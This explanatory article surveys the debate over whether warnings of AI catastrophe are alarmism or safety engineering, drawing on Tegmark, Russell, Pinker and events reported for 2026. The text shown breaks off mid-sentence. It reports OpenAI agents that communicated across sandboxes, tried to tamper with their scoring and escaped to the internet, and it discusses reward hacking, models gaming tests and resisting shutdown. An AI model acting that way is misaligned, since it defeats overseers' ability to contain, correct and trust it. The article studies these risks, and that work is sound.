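# Alarmism or Safety Engineering? The Dispute over Warnings of AI Catastrophe

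## What the dispute is about

The dispute over AI alarmism is a public argument about whether artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, and about how to regard the people who warn that it might. Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control, or human extinction. Critics call the people who warn of one alarmists, meaning that they raise more alarm than the evidence warrants, or "doomers", a mostly hostile label that some of them accept. Many of those who give the warnings answer that they are doing ordinary safety engineering. The physicist Max Tegmark compares it to the work NASA did before Apollo 11.

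The argument is more than a decade old, and for most of that time it was confined to researchers, philosophers and a few billionaires. It reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

### The catastrophe claim

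The general form of the claim has four steps. First, companies build systems more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Second, such a system has goals or habits of behaviour that its makers did not intend. Third, the makers try to correct it and fail because it can outplan them. Fourth, its actions cause irreversible harm. A system far more capable than people is called a superintelligence, and is so far hypothetical.

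An AI system can have goals that nobody gave it because developers train its behaviour rather than write it line by line. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers until the system's outputs score well, but a system can score well for reasons its makers did not have in mind. Researchers call this mismatch misalignment. The makers of a weak system notice the fault and retrain it, but a strong system might recognise a test and behave well until it ends, or resist a shutdown because it cannot achieve its goals while it is off. It would not have to be malicious to do this. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* illustrates the point with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 thought experiment, in which an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible turns the Earth into paper clip factories.

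People could also cause a catastrophe by using AI as a weapon. The economics blog Noahpinion describes an angry teenager who has an AI design a virus and orders it from a grey-market laboratory. Many biologists doubt that any AI could design such a virus from existing data. The blog replies that experts in other fields have also underestimated AI, which is a reason to be cautious about the biologists' doubts but is not evidence that the virus is possible. On nuclear war, Gulf News reports that researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, concluded in 2025 that AI could not "at present" bring about the use of nuclear weapons, because of the safeguards in command systems. They added that this could change if militaries make AI models part of their decision-making chain.

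Much of the disagreement arises because the general claim doesn't specify a weapon or a date. Coxon himself conceded that he finds it very difficult to convey specific scenarios. Advocates tend to think they don't need one, because something smarter than people will find a method if it wants them out of the way. To critics, this argument seems to skip the steps between wanting that outcome and achieving it.

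The dispute also depends on which harm is meant. Existential risk means a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Predicting either is a much stronger claim than predicting a disaster with a very large death toll. The columnist Gwynne Dyer, writing in the Cyprus Mail, thinks the chance of extinction is "probably vanishingly small" but that AI is quite capable of causing smaller catastrophes. Refuting the claim that AI will kill everyone by 2030 therefore does not refute Dyer's position.

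### Hazard, risk and speculation

Safety engineering is the discipline of finding the ways a system can cause harm and then designing, testing and operating it to prevent that harm. Engineers distinguish between hazard and risk, which people use interchangeably in ordinary speech. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions. Gas collecting in a closed kitchen is a hazard. Risk is the likelihood of the harm combined with its severity, which in the kitchen depend on how probable a spark is and who is in the house. An engineer can establish that a hazard exists long before anyone can quantify the risk.

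Speculation is a claim about what will happen that goes beyond the evidence available to check it. Every hazard analysis contains some, because it describes accidents that have not happened yet. An engineer can ask what would happen if a particular valve stuck without ever having seen it stick. The engineer can also test the valve, whereas nobody can test a superintelligence, so the two sides can agree on every definition here and still disagree about how much of the case for AI catastrophe is analysis and how much is guesswork.

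### Three charges in one word

"Alarmist" packs together three different complaints, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for the others.

Some critics say the warnings are unsupported. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risk, told Gulf News that the arguments "don't really hold water" and called them sci-fi. Judging this criticism requires checking what supports each step of the catastrophe claim, regardless of the character of the people who make it.

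Another complaint is that the danger is real but exaggerated. David Sacks, the investor who served as White House AI czar, took this line on a podcast in May 2025. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan piece on Sacks's side, quotes him as calling loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about", but the worries "hyped up to a level that there's simply no evidence for". Testing this complaint requires the exact claim, including its probability and date, but such details tend to change when claims are repeated. Dyer quotes Coxon as seeing a "strong chance" that everyone could die in the next two years. In Coxon's resignation posts, as reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears*, the claim is that builders of AI believe it *could* kill everyone by the end of the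 decade. A critic who shows that the two-year version is overblown may be refuting a claim that is not in the posts.

The remaining complaint is that the warning itself is insincere or harmful. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that talk of extinction can advertise a product's extraordinary power. Sacks went further in October 2025 and accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them for their own benefit. The useful evidence about sincerity is what people say in private and what they give up. But even an honest warning can do harm, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks that this has happened. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that people at the AI companies believe what they say, but argues that a decade of such talk has made those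 companies richer and more powerful, because investors take "dangerous" to mean "powerful". Testing that causal claim would require evidence of what investors did and why.

Whether people are sincere about a warning doesn't determine whether it is true. In 1844 followers of the American preacher William Miller left crops in the field because they expected the Second Coming on 22 October. They were wrong, and they suffered badly for it. A firm that sells smoke alarms profits from fear of fire, but its warning that houses can burn down is true.

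Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. That is decent evidence that he is sincere, but it doesn't show what a superintelligence would do. The sincerity of company heads is harder to judge. Noahpinion argues that a slowdown would let upstart competitors catch up, so leaders who ask for one must be truly afraid. A South Korean opinion piece, OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, interprets the same request as an attempt to hold back competitors who were already catching up. Both explanations fit the public facts, and the size of any hazard doesn't depend on which is right.

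### Who is arguing

Advocates argue that preventing an AI catastrophe deserves serious work now. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern AI, as well as many researchers and some chief executives at AI companies. Critics reject or discount the warnings on at least three grounds.

Technical sceptics such as Marcus and Guerrero-Saade doubt that AI systems have, or will soon have, the capabilities that the warnings depend on. The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes a related argument that the dangers will arrive slowly enough for people to see them and change course.

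Some critics think that talk of extinction takes attention from present harms, such as biased policing software, surveillance and badly paid data work. The science writer Philip Ball makes this complaint in the title of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026).

Opponents of regulation, including Sacks, fear that the warnings will lead to slow, expensive rules that entrench large firms and let China take the lead in AI. In August 2026 Sacks called one proposal for a federal body to test and approve models a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for long queues.

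Others group the participants differently. *AI Risks*, an October 2023 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, divides the field into doomsayers, reformers and warriors. The warriors are those who talk about AI in terms of national security and competition. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) object to the most common division, between an "ethics" camp worried about the present and a "safety" camp worried about the future. They find that both camps usually distrust the companies and support many of the same rules. On this account, the camps differ most over how likely AI is to escape control, and much of the quarrel over urgency, money and good faith follows from that difference.

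Individuals often hold views from more than one side. Marcus calls extinction by 2030 a fantasy, but he also says that AI carries many real risks, praises the best-known book on AI extinction for getting people to take them seriously, and defended Coxon against false stories about his career. Two long-standing opponents of environmental doom-saying wrote Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose title refers to the habit of stating a personal probability of AI catastrophe. They see little sign that AI agents act of their own volition, but they still want governments to account for what criminals and states could do with the tools. Sacks worries about a company training a superintelligence to feel free to refuse human instructions, which is close to what the advocates fear.

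### From 2014 to 2025

The public argument took its present form in 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, Elon Musk compared work on AI to summoning a demon, and Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. The best-remembered reply came in 2015, when the AI researcher Andrew Ng likened the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2017 Mark Zuckerberg called the doomsday talk irresponsible, and Musk said Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. Throughout this period, AI systems could do little outside narrow tasks.

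ChatGPT changed that. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Bristow and colleagues recount that some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers who also wanted to restrain the industry but thought the letter put speculative risks ahead of harms already occurring. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

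In 2025 the advocates lost political support. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office. In February Vice-President Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the autumn Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering.

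### September 2026

Coxon posted his resignation on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He added that this was "not a marketing stunt". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

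Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, Hinton from Google in 2023 and Daniel Kokotajlo from OpenAI in 2024, but had drawn nothing like this response. Noahpinion offers no firm explanation but suggests that people had been unsettled by recent AI results in mathematics, or by an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. A reply from Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, added to the response. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the probability of this happening within the next decade above 10 per cent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

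The qualifications got less attention. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that Hubinger and Coxon both said current models pose no threat of extinction. Mint reports that Coxon also told the news site Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, though he feared that the pressure to race would make it do so. His testimony is therefore strong evidence only of what people inside these companies believe. Marcus is roughly right to trust Coxon on the state of mind at the laboratories while doubting that people there know much about how the world works beyond their technical field. Ball is harsher and thinks that working in the industry makes a commentator less reliable.

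On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for slower AI development. He argued first that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control the result. His second reason was the Hugging Face attack, in which he saw a kind of misbehaviour that would be catastrophic in a more capable swarm of agents. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He presented this as a worry rather than a calculated estimate, and some experts told Gulf News that a takeover of a network as divided as the internet is far-fetched.

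His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to check safety practices and report incidents, as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments helping where the law would otherwise prevent this. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Under the plan, companies would keep training models but spend longer making each one safe.

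The essay also explains why its author had thought the 2023 pause letter premature. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so there was little to study. Alignment work on them would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". With current models, he wrote, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

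Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised evaluators of his own. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. It adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, while Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion to build faster. Reason's *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves* (2026) states the libertarian objection in its title. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

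### October to December 2026

The warnings spread to Meta, which had shown less interest in them. In November its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people could lose control of it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that members of Congress cited his post as a reason to halt advanced AI development.

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed a law built on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He again called a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable". By then Anthropic had done some of what *Reason* asked for. It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put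 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports a new 14-day wait before the company uses a frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei suggested a longer wait for the law, of 60 to 90 days.

Critics on both sides attacked the proposal. Sacks said that Anthropic's lobbyists wanted the rules to cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, about a hundredth of what the leading models use, so that small firms would carry the same burden as large ones. "The regulatory capture could not be more obvious," OhmyNews quotes him as writing. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, safety experts call the same plan too weak to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Sanders, responds to the plan there by demanding a ban on any AI too powerful for humans to control. Parks (2026), in *Dario Amodei renews call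 for AI guardrails with second public essay*, expects the matter to reach a decisive point in the next Congress, which the Democrats will lead.

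## The case that the concern is safety engineering

Max Tegmark has answered the charge of scaremongering in much the same way for about a decade. The best-known version is his 2018 TED talk, transcribed in Amara's *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*. He said that people sometimes tell him to stop talking about the dangers of AI because it is "Luddite scaremongering", but that at MIT, where he teaches, they call it safety engineering. Before launching Apollo 11, NASA worked through everything that could go wrong when it put people on top of explosive fuel tanks and sent them somewhere nobody could help them. Tegmark argued that this work "ensured the success of the mission", and he wanted people to do the same for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at all tasks.

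### The argument in steps

Part of the argument comes a little earlier in the talk. People made fire and cars safe by getting them wrong first, Tegmark says, and the fire extinguisher, the seat belt and the airbag came after the accidents. He calls this a "lousy strategy" for nuclear weapons and AGI. With that included, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Some technologies are so powerful that a single failure could do harm nobody can repair.
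2. AGI would be one of them, and people are trying to build it.
3. People cannot make such a technology safe by waiting for it to fail and learning from the failure.
4. They therefore have to find the possible failures beforehand, by thinking systematically about what could go wrong.
5. NASA's planners did this for Apollo 11. It was safety engineering, not scaremongering, and it made the mission succeed.
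6. People who think through what could go wrong with AGI are doing the same kind of work.

Therefore their work is not scaremongering, and people should do it before anyone builds AGI.

The second half of the conclusion, that people should do this work, rests on the first four premises and does not depend on the Apollo example. The first half needs premises 5 and 6. Premise 5 can be tested against the historical record. Critics are most likely to reject premise 6, because people can call their work safety engineering without meeting any of its standards. Tegmark's only support for it in the talk is the comparison with NASA.

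None of the premises includes a probability. In October 2015 Tegmark conceded in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover* that the things people worry about "don't exist" and might take 20, 50 or 100 years to arrive. He compared the situation to explaining the danger of nuclear weapons in 1925 and concluded only that "we should think about it now".

### What the reframing does

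People who treat the work as safety engineering can recommend precautions without defending a prediction about how likely disaster is. Tegmark does this in Vice's *The Divide Between People Who Hate and Love Artificial Intelligence*, an interview from around the publication of his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. Asked how worried he was, he dismissed the question of whether things were more likely to go well or badly as a "quibble" and turned to what people could do. He wanted them to fund AI safety research, negotiate a treaty limiting lethal autonomous weapons, and share the wealth that automation creates. A critic who thinks AI catastrophe very unlikely could support all three.

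Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, separates safety work from predictions of catastrophe even more clearly. In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a podcast debate with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, Russell said he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, after which people would either make the technology safe or restrict it. But he insisted that nobody can have that discussion without talking about failure modes, or ways a system can fail. An advocate can therefore consistently want safety work done without predicting catastrophe. Russell's optimism assumes that somebody does this work, so it is a poor reason to stop doing it. An engineer might likewise call a meltdown unlikely because the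 reactor has a good cooling system.

The reframing also presents the speaker as a supporter of the technology. When people ask Tegmark whether he is for or against AI, he asks them whether they are for or against fire. He says in VentureBeat's *Physicist Max Tegmark on the promise and pitfalls of artificial intelligence* that they are for fire that heats a home and against arson. He told Vice that stopping technology altogether would be a "suicide recipe", because an asteroid or a supervolcano would eventually wipe out humanity if it stopped improving its tools. Russell says that a nuclear engineer who worries about a meltdown isn't against electricity. He thinks the nuclear industry lost most of its business because it gave too little attention to risk before Chernobyl.

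Pinker draws a different lesson from nuclear power. He thinks vivid accidents frightened people away from a technology that would have saved many of the lives lost to fossil fuels. The two accounts are compatible, since an accident can be preventable and the public reaction to it excessive. But Pinker's account suggests that safety work can itself do harm if its talk of disasters frightens people into abandoning something useful.

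A remark Tegmark made in 2022 seems to go against his own argument. In *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), he describes how he advises students on their careers. A student who only lists what could go wrong will become "a paranoid hypochondriac", he said, without even improving her odds, and he thought society was making the same mistake about its future. The two positions are consistent if the list serves a goal. NASA's planners were trying to reach the Moon, and the TED talk spends several minutes on what sort of future people should want from AI. The remark is still a useful warning that even a long list of fears can be worthless.

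### Bridges and reactors

Russell once said that nobody talks about building bridges that don't fall down, because "they just call it building bridges". He meant that safety is part of the job and that AI researchers should stop treating it as someone else's subject. Pinker quoted the line in their debate to argue the other side. If safety is part of building anything, he said, competent engineers will see to it without warnings of human extinction. He gave the example of a car designer, who installs brakes, a steering wheel and a muffler as well as trying to get from A to B as fast as possible.

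The bridge comparison describes a mature profession, so it can't settle whether AI development has become one. A former engineer's essay, *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, points out that a bridge designer knows exactly what a bridge must do, including how much it may sway under a given load. Nobody can write a comparable specification for an AI that runs a company on its own.

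Russell's own argument centres on this missing specification. In what he calls the standard model of AI, designers give a machine an objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. Adding more objectives, as Pinker's car designer does, doesn't change the structure, because together they still amount to one ranking of possible futures. The designers will leave out things they care about but never thought to mention. Russell's example is the colour of the sky, which is on nobody's list of human values, although many people would be upset if it turned orange with pink stripes. The machine is free to change whatever the designers omitted, and will often push it to an extreme if that improves the score even slightly. For example, a heating controller told only to minimise the gas bill would turn the boiler off, even in January.

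Pinker called such designs "self-evidently moronic" and doubted that engineers needed a warning. Russell responded by recounting an exchange with Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, who had also said that only someone extremely stupid would put a wrong objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. Russell asked him about optimizing for click-through, or choosing what people see by how likely they are to click on it. LeCun said Facebook had dropped it years ago because it was the incorrect objective. The story is good evidence that competent companies sometimes make this mistake, but it does little to support warnings of catastrophe, since Facebook noticed the problem and changed the objective.

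Russell's comparison with reactor design illustrates what he wants from AI researchers. Suppose a designer proposes to cool a reactor with molten sodium. A colleague points out that if the sodium reaches the water on the turbine side, the resulting explosion could rip open the containment. The colleague has named a component, an event and a consequence without predicting that the event will happen, and the designer can now change the pipes.

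Pinker accepted all this for reactors and said he was "obviously" in favour of anticipating failures and testing systems before use. But he regarded the AI scenarios, such as an AI giving everyone tumours in order to study cancer, as speculation "on how the human species might end" rather than ordinary engineering. Russell doubted that testing was as reliable as Pinker assumed. Intel ran billions of test calculations on its Pentium chip and still missed a fault in the arithmetic circuitry. Testing an AI that acts in the world is much harder, because the result depends on the world as well as on the program.

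By this stage of the debate, Russell and Pinker agree that engineers should look for failures in advance. They disagree about premise 6, specifically whether the AI scenarios resemble the sodium leak closely enough to deserve an engineer's time. I think Russell has the stronger argument about wrong objectives, because he can describe the mechanism and point to a real case. Pinker has a point about the stories used to illustrate it, which usually give a machine one crude goal and control of the whole planet.

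### Accidents in machine learning

In June 2016, six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI and two universities recast the worry about AI as a problem of accidents. Their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), defines an accident as a case in which a designer had some task in mind but the system built for it produced "harmful and unexpected results". It mentions the public discussion of superintelligent agents but sets it aside, because extreme scenarios can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision".

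Their running example is a robot that cleans an office, which can go wrong in five ways:

- It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route (a negative side effect).
- It switches off its own vision so that it no longer finds any mess (reward hacking).
- It throws away a phone because nobody can check every item it picks up (a failure of scalable oversight).
- It tries out a wet mop on an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration).
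- It takes habits learned in an office onto a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift, a change between the training environment and the place of use).

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) uses a cleaning robot to illustrate five kinds of accident. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, or switch off its camera because it is rewarded for seeing no mess. It might also cut corners when people can't check its work often enough, put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out new ways to clean, or use habits learned in an office that are dangerous in a factory. The first two are small-scale examples of the problem Russell describes, in which a machine is given the wrong objective. The other three can happen even if the designer knows what the robot should do.

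The paper's vase example shows how the concern can be treated as an engineering problem. A designer can easily penalize a robot for breaking a vase, but can't list everything else it might break. So the paper considers penalizing change in general, measured as the distance *d*(*sᵢ*, *s*₀) between the room's present state, *sᵢ*, and its initial state, *s*₀. This fails because the robot would then try to prevent every change, including those made by the people who work there. A better version compares what happens when the robot acts with what would have happened if it had stood still. But standing still isn't always harmless, for instance when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box. Each proposal has a specific flaw that other researchers can try to fix, whatever they believe about the risk of catastrophe.

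An example as specific as a broken vase is evidence for a mechanism, but it is weak evidence about the scale of the harm. Amodei and colleagues argue that the problems will matter more as systems gain autonomy, because people cannot always correct a machine that controls an industrial process directly. That is a reason to study the problems early, but a reader can accept the whole paper and still think extinction very unlikely.

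Some researchers found even this modest programme too theoretical. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five problems with real failures. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. The software had failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, but American accident investigators named Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause. Managers could check on their operators but rarely did. In a fatal Tesla crash two years earlier, the driver could have overridden the car but had come to rely on it too much. Raji and Dobbe conclude that safety work should start from real cases and include the organisations around the machine. Three chosen cases can't show how often organisations are to blame, but they do show that a list of algorithmic failures leaves out some causes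 of accidents.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a later survey that added to the field's own list the monitoring of AI systems and the safety of their surroundings, such as defence against cyberattacks. It also warns that the usual methods of software safety assume that people explicitly programmed the system's control structure. In a trained model, that structure is encoded in numbers that nobody can easily interpret. AI researchers can therefore have the same aims as engineers but lack many of their tools, which complicates premise 6.

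### From foresight to stopping

The modest claim that people should think about failures in advance does not support the stronger claim that catastrophe is likely and that work should therefore stop. NASA's planners listed possible failures and then launched the rocket. A list of possible disasters is not a sufficient reason to stop, since one could be written for every airliner that flies. Showing that catastrophe is likely takes evidence about how often the failures would occur, and justifying a stop also takes evidence that no less drastic remedy would work.

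Tegmark's TED talk contains claims of both kinds. Near the end he says that if people bumble into AGI unprepared, it will "probably be the biggest mistake in human history", perhaps even leading to extinction. This warning applies only if people are unprepared, so it is milder than a forecast of doom, but nothing in the Apollo story supports the "probably". His other example, that people wiped out the West African black rhino without hating rhinos, illustrates how a more intelligent species can destroy another by accident, but it isn't evidence of how likely AI is to do the same to people.

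Both sides can misuse the difference between predicting a catastrophe and guarding against one. An advocate might claim that AI will probably kill everyone and, when asked for evidence, say that this is only safety engineering. A critic might refute the prediction and conclude that no safety engineering is needed.

The advocates reply that a sufficiently severe harm justifies precautions even at low probability. Kevin Esvelt, a biotechnologist at MIT, made this argument when he appeared with Tegmark in a 2026 discussion published by Masters of Scale. He said no parent would send a child to a summer camp with a "1 percent risk of death", and asked why a whole society should accept that risk.

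The arithmetic behind this is simple. Expected harm is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by its severity. A 1 per cent chance of killing all of the roughly 8 billion people alive comes to 80 million expected deaths, and a chance of one in 10,000 still comes to 800,000. On this way of reckoning, a precaution is worth taking if

Δ*p* × *L* > *C*

where Δ*p* is the amount by which it lowers the probability, *L* is the loss and *C* is the cost of the precaution, in the same units as the loss. A large *L* can make up for a small Δ*p*, which is why the reply works well for cheap measures such as research and testing. It can't rescue a precaution that leaves the probability where it was, however terrible the catastrophe.

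Stopping also means giving up more than testing does. Parents turn down the camp because the child loses little by staying at home, but they might accept a 1 per cent risk of death in an operation to cure a fatal disease. Esvelt and Tegmark both hope AI will be something like that operation. In the same discussion, Tegmark talks of curing diseases that doctors call incurable, and Esvelt, whose grandparents are nearly 99, is furious that people have to wither and die. An advocate of stopping can reasonably answer that the operation could wait until the surgeon is better trained, but the delay would harm people who are already ill.

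Pinker objects that the severity argument proves too much. If extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, any extinction scenario with a probability above zero deserves attention, including the evolution of "toxic killer gerbils". Russell replied that he would want to discuss the gerbils too if companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding them. Investment on that scale makes it more likely that somebody will build very capable AI, which separates the case from an idle fantasy, but it doesn't show that such an AI would escape control.

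Pinker's objection also does not apply to someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent, or above 10 per cent, as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic did in September 2026, because those numbers are far from infinitesimal. But an advocate who uses them has to defend them, and so loses one of the main advantages of reframing the concern as safety engineering, which was that nobody needed to argue about odds.

### Tegmark's later demands

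Tegmark's demands have grown since 2017, when he asked for research, a weapons treaty and a fairer division of wealth. Wiblin and Harris record that in 2022 he found it hard to imagine humanity stopping "for a little bit" to make AI safe. Within a year his institute published the letter asking for such a pause.

In October 2025, Nobel laureates and celebrities signed another statement from the institute. The statement called for a ban on superintelligent AI until experts agree that people can develop it safely (The World, *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, 2025).

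In the 2026 discussion, Tegmark repeated the Apollo story, adding "doomerism" to the insults, and said that he has had no nightmares about the reactor on MIT's campus because its designers thought through how it could fail. He ended with a new argument about the law. A health inspector who finds 17 rats in a sandwich shop can forbid the owner to sell sandwiches, he said, but has no power to stop the same person from releasing a superintelligence. He wants independent evaluators to test potentially dangerous AI systems before release, much as drug companies have to run clinical trials. He expects that companies would then leave advanced virology out of the training data for ordinary products, so that users could not extract it.

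Compulsory testing goes beyond the modest claim because it gives someone outside the company the power to refuse approval. But it is a familiar extension of safety engineering, and people can support it without believing that catastrophe is likely. It does require a test that works. A health inspector can recognize a rat, but evaluators have no comparably simple way to establish that a superintelligence would remain under control.

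The 2025 statement goes further than requiring inspection of each product before sale. It would prohibit a technology until its builders have satisfied the experts. To support this, the Apollo argument needs the additional premise that people don't know how to control a superintelligence and won't learn in time if development continues. Tegmark believes something close to this. In the 2026 discussion, he complained about people who admit they are closer to building superintelligence than to controlling it but want to build it anyway.

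He hasn't simply contradicted his younger self. The "suicide recipe" was stopping technology in general, while the statement is aimed at one kind of AI. He also had new evidence. By 2022 he thought AI had reached its abilities at the time sooner than he had hoped, through systems that people understood very poorly. That is a defensible reason to change his mind, and an engineer who can't show that a rocket is safe can reasonably refuse to launch it. But the statement makes the end of the ban depend on agreement among experts, so a temporary ban would become permanent if nobody could devise a test they accept.

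## The case that the concern is speculation

If a ban ends when experts accept a test, it is unclear what they would be testing, since nobody has built a superintelligence or knows how to build one. Some sceptics think this makes most of the worry speculative. Others expect very capable AI but dispute the reasoning that it would lead to catastrophe.

### A machine nobody has designed

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, argues that engineers can't make a machine safe before they know its design, just as they couldn't have made jet engines safe before anyone invented them. Engineers make things safe by changing particular parts, and nobody yet knows what parts human-level AI will have. LeCun also expects it to need a design quite unlike today's language models, so studying those models may not help much to make it safe.

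Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars is more about priorities. His point is that overpopulation might be a real problem there one day, but people who work on it now are wasting time they could spend on problems that exist. Ng was still unpersuaded in 2023, when he answered the one-sentence statement on extinction with a letter to his readers, *Existential Risk?*, and asked for a conversation about "the realistic risks".

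Stuart Russell replies to Ng that companies are trying to build AGI, whereas nobody was trying to populate Mars. He has said a fairer comparison would be a project to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. This reply works well against Ng, and it gets stronger each year as investment in AI grows. It works less well against LeCun, because people planning a trip to Mars already know what humans need to breathe, while LeCun argues that we don't yet know how AGI will be designed.

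LeCun is right about remedies, but people can often identify a hazard before they have a design. Any vessel that carries a crew under water needs an air supply, however it is powered. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes a similarly general hazard, a robot breaking a vase, which doesn't depend on how the robot works. But an engineer can build very little from a hazard described so generally.

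The prematurity argument also holds only for a time. Dario Amodei accepted a version of it in 2023, when he thought the pause letter was premature, but says it no longer applies. His best evidence is the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, OpenAI had put its agents in separate sandboxes, or closed test environments, and given them hacking tasks, some of them effectively impossible. The agents found a way to communicate, divided up the work, and tried to interfere with the scoring. They got out to the internet, and many reached Hugging Face while looking for help with the tasks.

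Researchers from two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, then studied how the agents had behaved. In 2015 there was no such behaviour to study. If LeCun is right about the design of human-level AI, some of what they learned won't apply to it, though nobody can say how much. But that is no reason for a company to neglect the safety of agents it already runs.

### Pinker on intelligence and domination

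Steven Pinker thinks the catastrophe scenarios contain two confusions about what intelligence is, so his main objections would apply even if someone published a design for a superintelligence.

One mistake, in Pinker's view, is to treat intelligence as a single quantity. The scale he attributes to the doomers runs from animals through dull people, clever people and AI to an all-knowing superintelligence. He thinks of an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. However good it is, it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment, just as a brilliant virologist still has to wait for cultures to grow.

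The other confusion is between intelligence and a wish to dominate. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and it doesn't determine which goals a system has. People have both intelligence and a wish to dominate because they evolved in competition with one another, but engineers who design an intelligent machine don't have to give it that wish.

Pinker thinks these mistakes persist because of the kind of reasoning used by people who worry about AI. In a statement that the economist Tyler Cowen published on Marginal Revolution as *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker called their discussions "unmoored from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, real AI" and much else. He said they start with a couple of assumptions and build a chain of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Cowen found this harsh but said his own view was not far from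 it.

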